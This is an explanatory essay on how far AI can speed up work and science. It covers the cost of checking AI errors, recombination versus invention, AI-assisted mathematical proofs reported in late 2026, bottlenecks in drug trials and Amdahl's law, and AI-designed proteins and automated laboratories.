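The problem may disappear as models improve. In the example, raising the model's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the total cost from $273 to about $72, most of which is for the check. With these figures, skipping the check becomes cheaper once the model makes fewer than about one error in 160 answers. Accuracy is already approaching this level for some work, such as the physics calculations on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 out of 50 right.

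The more a missed error costs, the more accurate a model must be before people can stop checking its answers. If a missed error cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the check would remain worthwhile until the model made fewer than one error in about 16,000 answers. A model could therefore be accurate enough to draft routine letters without review long before it was accurate enough to prescribe drugs that way.

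Progress is also uneven. False legal citations, for example, rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. People may check less carefully when errors become rare, a tendency known as automation bias. If the model's accuracy rises to 99 per cent but the professional catches only 20 per cent of errors, the total cost is about $131 instead of $72. That is still less than half the original cost, so better models save money even if they make people careless.

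Rabanser and colleagues consider a stronger version of the reply, that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a model that is always right is perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks. As long as agents make mistakes, two equally accurate ones can need very different amounts of supervision.

### AI checkers

The other reply is that AI can do the checking. Even an imperfect AI checker can save a lot of money. Suppose one costs $1 and catches 60 per cent of errors before the professional sees the draft. If the professional still catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors, the total in the example falls from $273 to about $142. But if the AI catches only errors that the professional would have caught anyway, the total falls only to about $271. An AI checker is therefore most useful when it catches errors that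 the other checkers miss.

Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second, much cheaper model chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of questions and added about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. It also raised the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was present, from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. In medicine, Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different developers did better than models reviewing their own work or that of another model from the same developer, but the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

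AI checkers still miss many errors and raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and asked agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding agent Claude Code, found only 62.8 per cent of the errors, but 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts contained inserted errors. Errors are much rarer in typical briefs, so a larger share of the flags there would be false. Some failures were mainly due to the free database, which lacked certain cases and page numbers, rather than the models' ability.

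Checkers for scientific references have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 references that had no problems. The cost formula assumes that correct results always pass. If the $50 check in the example rejected half of them, the cost per accepted result would rise from $273 to about $534, because the user would pay for more attempts and errors would make up a larger share of what passed.

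AI judges may also disagree about how good an answer is. A study cited in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) found almost no agreement between language models on absolute scores.

Better models and AI checkers can together make human checks rare, but a firm must first measure how often errors get through. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 160, it would have to check about 480 randomly chosen results and find no errors, which would cost $24,000 at $50 each. For a rate below one in 16,000, it would need about 48,000 checks, at a cost of $2.4 million. These numbers are too low, because the professional doing the checks will miss some errors. The firm would also need a new sample for each new model or different kind of task.

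## New ideas and recombined ideas

An AI could give correct answers at almost no cost and still be limited to ideas that people already had. People often argue that language models have this limit because they learn from human text and can only recombine what is in it, and that a machine that only recombines cannot drive a change like the industrial revolution. *Recombination* means making something new by joining existing ideas or methods. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave this view of language models its best-known image by describing a model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of its training text.

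The argument depends on two claims, that language models only recombine existing ideas and that recombination is not enough for transformation. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect the models to transform the economy, if most human inventions turned out to be recombinations too.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three ways of having a new idea in *The Creative Mind* (1990):

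- *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
- *Exploring* stays within the rules of a style or field and finds something that the rules allow but nobody has produced, such as a new chess opening.
- *Transforming* changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that the old rules excluded. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

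Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. A model that reinvents a published method is creative only in the first, weaker sense, and the world gains no new method from it.

Given these distinctions, the claim that models "only recombine" is ambiguous. At a low enough level, everything is a recombination. Every English novel rearranges 26 letters, and a proof in Lean combines a few axioms and rules of inference. In that sense people only recombine too, so the claim cannot explain why AI would achieve less than they do. It distinguishes AI from people only if it means that models can combine existing ideas but cannot explore or transform a field.

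### How far combining can go

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on combination in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared research to plant breeding, in which growers cross existing varieties and keep the best results. With *n* ideas, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

because each idea can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, a thousand make 499,500, and ten thousand make almost 50 million.

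Suppose one pair in a hundred yields a useful idea, which is then added to the stock of ideas and can be combined with others. The table compares researchers who can test every new pair with researchers who can test only 5,000 pairs per round.

| Round | Ideas, with unlimited testing | Ideas, with 5,000 tests a round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 212 | 200 |
| 3 | 324 | 250 |
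| 4 | 624 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,044 | 350 |

With limited testing, the stock grows by 50 ideas a round however many pairs are waiting, and after five rounds more than 36,000 pairs remain untested. Weitzman's main point was that possible ideas soon become so plentiful that growth depends on the capacity to turn them into usable ones. On this theory, AI could add a great deal if it can test combinations as well as suggest them, but little if it only suggests them faster.

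The patent record fits the theory well. In 2015 Hyejin Youn and her colleagues used the US patent office's technology codes to study inventions from 1790 to 2010. They found that inventors were creating entirely new technologies at a sharply slower rate, but kept producing new combinations of existing ones at a steady rate.

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson combined findings from two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group was about Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. These papers reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together too easily. The other group reported that fish oil thinned the blood and reduced clumping. Swanson therefore proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

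All the facts he used had been published, but nobody had published the conclusion he drew from them. Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues tested fish oil in a controlled trial with 32 patients. It delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but did not help those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. The hypothesis came from reading, but a trial was needed to learn that it held only for some patients.

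### Experts' judgements of AI research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested whether a model could propose new research. They paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same seven topics. After software put all the proposals into the same style, 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which the AI had written. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could have been due to chance.

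Of 4,000 rough ideas the agent generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Weitzman's arithmetic counts all *possible* pairs, but a model that keeps returning to the same few hundred gets little benefit from the millions of others.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned 43 other researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the AI and 19 from humans. Each participant spent more than 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. When new reviewers judged the papers, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

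In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for uncredited sources in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one without giving credit. Standard plagiarism software missed the borrowing because the wording had changed. The reviewers in the 2024 study had not been asked to search this hard, so undisclosed borrowing may have inflated the AI's novelty scores.

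Together these studies are good evidence that the models of 2024 recombined existing ideas more than they appeared to. By December 2026 those models were several generations old. The more recent evidence also avoids the weakness of novelty ratings, because the results are timed or checked with a proof checker.

### Where the NanoGPT improvements came from

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to compare the cost of agents and people, has a public history of every record. In an April note, METR (2026) classified 77 records by the origin of the idea. Together, the 36 contributors had made training 31 times faster.

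| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Switching to the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | Using a connection pattern from image models | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimizer, a new way to adjust a model's numbers | 1.6-fold |

Speed-ups multiply, so their shares of the total gain have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, imported and adapted ideas account for about 86 per cent of the gain, so most of the progress in this narrow area of AI research came from applying existing ideas.

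Inventions became more common as the contest went on, presumably because contributors had used up the existing ideas that were easy to import. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon's share of the speed-up understates its importance, because it was also adopted outside the contest in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Even ideas classed as inventions can combine earlier ones. METR rates the "bigram hash embedding", which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, as both deep and invented. It combines a 2017 technique with ideas from a recent DeepSeek design. One METR researcher made these classifications with help from Claude Code, and someone else might distinguish adapted ideas from invented ones differently.

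Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four used shallow or moderate ideas that were either imported or adapted. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a fault people had missed for months. Four cases are too few to show that agents cannot invent. If a third of recent records are inventions, four chosen at random would include none about 20 per cent of the time. It is also unknown how many attempts failed before these succeeded, or how closely people directed the agents.

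The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on the same contest with much less human help and published about 10,000 run logs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. In Boden's terms, these agents were good at combining existing ideas but explored only close to where they started.

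Human contributors did not find new ideas easily either. According to The Decoder, those METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

### The mathematics of late 2026

The claim that models cannot explore is much harder to defend in mathematics, where AI settled three famous questions in just over two weeks.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof he had found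 with Claude. The proof also covers a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Many of the proof's ingredients are old. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on an easier version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. He built a function that vanishes several times over at every solution of an equation. Such a function can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over.

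The new proof imitates it with a chain of *theta lifts*, an established operation that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the other main tools, including Galois representations, which also have a long history in number theory. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing that the chain should have about √x steps for a sum over primes up to x.

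A written version of the proof makes it possible to see why that length works. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, bounds the same determinant from above and below, which gives

D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI

Here *R* contains the error in a weighted count of primes, and *m* is the number of steps in the chain. *D* is the dimension of a certain space and *n* the dimension of a part that nearly fills it. *A* is a large quantity common to both bounds, while *L* and *I* are error terms. Rearranging gives

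nmR ≤ (n − D)(A + L) + 4DL + 2DI

The first term on the right is never positive, because n is at most D and A + L is not negative. Dropping it, and using the fact that n is almost equal to D, leaves roughly

R ≤ (4L + 2I)/m

The chain length divides the error. With about √x steps, the bound reaches the square-root accuracy that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

Liu cites only existing literature for the results the proof relies on, so one could call the proof a recombination. But no earlier paper contained the chain, its length or this comparison of determinants, and number theorists had been looking for a route to the hypothesis for over 150 years. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be the subject's "Move 37", after a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players in 2016. That move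 was exploration in Boden's scheme, since it was legal under rules thousands of years old but hardly any strong player would have considered it.

Alpöge planned to join two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude's work towards the right analogue. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody can measure how much he contributed, because nobody can rerun the discovery without him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related AI result, to 16 November, so the proof built on a result that was less than six weeks old.

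The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which move the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, a rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis invariant. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles make sense, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Without that condition, the answer is easily shown to be yes, because one can take any non-zero point, apply the operator repeatedly, and form all finite sums of multiples of the starting point and the results.

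The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the proof. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, but their methods left the Hilbert space case open. Claude's operator consists of small blocks that shift coordinates along, linked so that no closed subspace is invariant except the two trivial ones. The shifts are textbook material, but the way they are linked is new. The mathematician Cătălin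 Badea has already published an explanation of this "coupled-block construction".

The result was not an obvious next step from the earlier counterexamples. In 2023 Enflo himself posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace. The model also did not succeed through sheer length, since the Lean files have 3,753 lines, compared with 17 million for the first version of the Riemann proof.

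**Exotic four-dimensional spheres.** Two spaces can match continuously, as if made of rubber, without matching smoothly, since a smooth match allows no creases. In 1956, John Milnor found a seven-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture said that no such "exotic" sphere exists in four dimensions. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, and that the papers extend the result to infinitely many.

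The tools were again familiar to specialists. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) identifies two lines of proof in the papers. One uses Khovanov homology, which comes from the study of knots, and the other counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. Qiuyu Ren and Michael Willis had used Khovanov homology in 2024 to tell apart other four-dimensional spaces that match continuously but not smoothly. According to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, the Lean proof takes a different approach, which fills in doughnut-shaped gaps and counts monopoles. The spheres are new, but specialists have not yet had time to decide how much of the method is new.

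### Proofs that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs give no insight. Days after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Even the prose version that Alpöge held back ran to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

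In Weitzman's model, growth depends on each new idea joining the stock of ideas that people can combine. A proof that nobody can follow adds a theorem to that stock but no method.

Within nine days, people assisted by AI had extracted the method from the original proof and reused it, which weakened the objection. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original. By 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath had independently used the same determinant strategy to extend the result to the zeta functions of many other number systems.

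Liu's nearly 700 pages of prose do not yet give a simple reason why the theorem is true. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to focus less on producing proofs and more on digesting them, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If he is right, then in mathematics Weitzman's bottleneck has moved from testing ideas to absorbing them.

### Why exact checking favours search

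Suppose a model's attempts at a hard problem succeed one time in 10,000. Over *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

With 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 99.3 per cent. The model would produce about five correct proofs, and a checker that never accepts an invalid proof would identify them. At $2 an attempt, each correct proof would cost about $20,000, which is cheap for a famous theorem.

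Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad attempts. It would pass the same five correct results along with about 500 wrong ones, so 99 per cent of what it accepted would be wrong. More attempts would not improve that share, because they would add correct and wrong results in the same proportion. A 1 per cent error rate in the checker can therefore make a model that is nearly always wrong almost worthless, even if the same model would be extremely useful with an exact checker.

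Exact checks also help during training, because a developer can reward a model for every proof that passes and doesn't have to pay anyone to read it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. The NanoGPT results only partly support this. Every attempt there can be scored with a clock, but the agents made only small gains, perhaps because each attempt needs expensive chip time and timings vary by chance.

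Testing research ideas takes far more work than checking mathematical proofs. In the 2025 study, carrying out 43 research ideas took more than 4,300 hours of expert work. Rubinstein reports that six proof checkers needed five hours of computer time to approve the short version of the Riemann proof. Models with the same creative ability could therefore have a weak record on research proposals and a strong one in mathematics. However, the models that did the mathematics were also newer, so the difference in checking cannot explain the whole gap.

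### Which claim survives

An AI that could only recombine existing ideas could still supply a very large number of inventions. Combining existing technologies has produced a steady flow of inventions for two centuries, and imported or adapted ideas accounted for most of the progress in the NanoGPT contest. If joining known theorems in a new order can settle the Riemann hypothesis, recombination can do far more than the word suggests. Some inventions may still need a wholly new principle.

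The claim that models only recombine existing ideas now holds only in a much narrower form. The 2026 proofs did more than join finished ideas, since they contain constructions that experts had failed to find in decades of searching. But none of them clearly transformed a field in Boden's sense, because they solve three problems that people had posed long before, and do so within the existing rules of mathematics. An AI would refute even the narrower claim if it invented a fruitful new subject or asked a question that mathematicians then spent years on. Most human researchers never do either, though together they have produced most of modern science.

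## Experiments, trials and the speed of science

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a drug helps people. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites estimates that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. AI can speed up the thinking involved but shortens the waiting much less, because cells grow and diseases progress at their own pace.

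### One drug from hypothesis to use

A drug project usually starts with a hypothesis that changing the activity of some protein, the *target*, will help against a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then design, make and test many variants until one is potent, safe enough and stable in the body. Toxicologists test the best candidate in animals, and if it does no serious harm, doctors begin trials in people.

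AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual size of these trials, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 people. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each step takes and how many projects survive it. The last column below shows where AI could save time.

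| Step | Years | Projects that pass | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% | Choice of target, first designs |
| Develop the promising ones | 1.5 | 75% | Design, and some of the synthesis and testing |
| Refine the best | 2 | 85% | The same |
| Animal and other safety studies | 1 | 69% | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | Recruitment and paperwork |
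| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | Recruitment, choice of patients |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | Recruitment, data handling |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% | Writing and reading the application |

The steps take 13.5 years in total. Only about 4 per cent of projects pass every step, so a company has to start about 24 for each drug it brings to market. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first real test of the original hypothesis in patients. A molecule can work as its designers intended and still fail there if the target matters less to the disease than they thought.

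Published rates vary widely. In the FDA figures, only 25 to 30 per cent of drugs move on from phase 3. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, found a rate of 58 per cent for 2011 to 2020, but also that trials and review took 10.5 years, compared with 8 years in the table.

During the trials, the company also has to learn to manufacture the drug in large, identical batches. Under international guidelines, it should have at least 12 months of storage data on three batches before approval, and better software cannot shorten that period.

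### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a fraction *f* of the total time becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of a research project 100 times faster. Then the overall speedup, S, is 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. Making that 60 per cent a million times faster would hardly increase S further, because the other 40 per cent would still take as long as before.

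In the drug example, the first three steps take 4.5 of the 13.5 years. If AI made them 100 times faster, the total would fall to about 9 years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. Even that overstates the speed-up, because chemists spend much of those 4.5 years making and testing molecules.

The law assumes that the remaining work stays the same. AI could also choose more informative experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them. If the number of experiments that have to follow one another falls by a factor of *m*, the formula becomes

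S = 1 / (f/k + (1 − f)/m)

With *f* and *k* unchanged, halving the number of experiments raises the speed-up from 2.5 to 4.9, and quartering the number raises the speed-up to 9.4. Once the thinking is fast, almost all further gains come from changing *m*.

How large *m* can be depends on the problem. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 recipes works. Someone who tries them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If each test could rule out half of the remaining recipes, ten tests would be enough. Even the best-designed tests with two possible results can't do better than that on average, unless earlier knowledge has excluded some recipes. A laboratory with enough equipment could also try all 1,000 at once, which costs more but takes only one round.

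Better choices may help drug development most by reducing failures. If AI chose targets so well that the pass rate in phase 2 doubled to 68 per cent, the share of drugs that get from phase 1 to approval would rise from 12 to 23 per cent. The same number of phase 1 trials would produce about twice as many medicines, though no single drug would reach patients sooner.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

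In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in *Machines of Loving Grace* how much difference extra intelligence makes to a task. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its *marginal return*. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, and Amodei expected very capable AI to meet similar shortages. He imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His list of what would still hold it back has five entries:

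- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits, through laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
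- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack transistors.

Amodei expected all of these limits except the physical laws to loosen over time. An AI could, for instance, invent a test on cells that replaces one on animals. He guessed that AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but was very sceptical that it could deliver a century's worth in one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

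His main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive over half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing with CRISPR or new kinds of microscope. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or large budgets. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

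That last point relies partly on hindsight. A biologist in 1990 had thousands of other obscure findings to look into and no sign that CRISPR was the valuable one. A very large number of AI researchers could investigate them all, but they would need laboratories.

Amodei also argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports him on this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs roughly

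n = 16/d²

patients in each group, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. If *d* is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. If the drug works four times as well, 25 are enough.

However, a stronger effect doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it before there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm takes five years to appear, researchers have to follow those people for at least five years to see it. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of fast approval, which he says took nine months. Pfizer's main trial had about 44,000 volunteers, and American regulators at first granted only an emergency authorisation.

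Other readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In a reply under the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader questions how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks have no way around them. Some rules are changing. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, partly in favour of computer models and lab-grown tissue. Still, doubting that a bottleneck is permanent does not show how to get around it.

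### Jones on bottlenecks in research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a model. The effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and how badly progress suffers when other tasks lag behind. In the version Jones uses most, tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, and machines of all kinds start with a third of research spending. He then supposes that they become infinitely productive at every task they do:

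| Human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

The first row is higher than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives when a third of the work takes no time, because the laboratory also no longer has to pay for that third. It can therefore spend 1.5 times as much on everything else, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. The second gain exists only where extra money speeds up the work, for example by paying for more technicians, and no amount of money can shorten a three-year follow-up.

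AI is also only one kind of research machine. If it can do only half of what machines do in research, and microscopes, centrifuges and buildings account for the rest, the value in the first row falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, and in his model this requires it to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks. Beyond that threshold, taking over more tasks helps more than becoming more productive at each one. To speed up progress tenfold, machines must be 100 times as productive if they take over 60 per cent of the human tasks, but only ten times as productive if they take over 80 per cent.

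The evidence is weakest on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones takes their strength from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of fields. They varied the people on a team, not the machines. His other argument is more intuitive. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

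Jones and Amodei reach different conclusions, but both expect physical work to limit progress, and Jones accepts that a very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software enormously. Much of their disagreement is about how much laboratory work can be automated. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments through robots or by telling people what to do. In Jones's terms, though, AI has not taken over an experiment if a technician still has to do it.

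### Laboratories run by software

In an automated laboratory, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results determine what the software tries next. The best-known early example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. Its software chose recipes based on the scientific literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from X-ray patterns. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

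Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They thought the software had missed *disorder* in about two-thirds of them. The predicted compound had two metals in separate, fixed positions, but in the actual powder the metals probably shared the same positions at random, which would make the powder a known material. Ceder's team defended the results as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better.

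The critics had the stronger case on novelty. The robots made dozens of powders with very little help, which was an achievement. But the laboratory could produce samples faster than its software could reliably identify them, and human specialists had to sort out the results afterwards.

In more recent systems, a language model designs the experiments. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best cut the cost of the protein by about 40 per cent compared with the best published method. This result is easier to trust than the A-Lab's, because measuring how much protein a mixture makes is simpler than proving that a material is new. However,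 the mixtures were tested on only one protein, and the reactions were small and quick enough to run in huge numbers, unlike most experiments in medicine.

### Proteins designed by GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and ordinary code instead of the specialised models scientists usually use, such as RFdiffusion. The company Onava then made and tested the proteins.

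In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs, or 10.9 per cent, bound to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 per cent, but on a partly different set of targets. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

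Hit rates varied widely between targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successes were for one target, the immune protein IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If the designs were split evenly between targets, the rates were 28 and 1.6 per cent. A laboratory would then need to test about seven designs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit on IL-17A, and about 150 for the same chance on TrkA. A laboratory that tests hundreds of proteins at a time can manage either number, so an average hit rate of 11 per cent is already useful for this step.

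The models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. In a second experiment, they redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch the target, and 70 per cent of the 182 new versions bound to it. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required fragment, OpenAI's strongest internal model scored 43.7 per cent and RFdiffusion scored 27.8 per cent. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI had earlier cautioned that such computer-only tests are "often of limited value" because higher scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

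Binding is an early test. As oaoage notes, researchers would still have to establish that a protein does not bind to other targets, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. These designs belong to the first step in the table of drug development.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The furthest along of these drugs is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill being developed by the Japanese company Takeda. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that its phase 3 trials covered nearly 3,000 people. Chu's *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* describes a direct comparison in which it did better than Sotyktu, an approved rival. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA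 to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends on the definition, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Zasocitinib blocks the same enzyme as Sotyktu, TYK2, so the target was not new. Approval would be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but much weaker evidence that AI can find the causes of disease. Phase 2 failures tend to come from mistakes about those causes.

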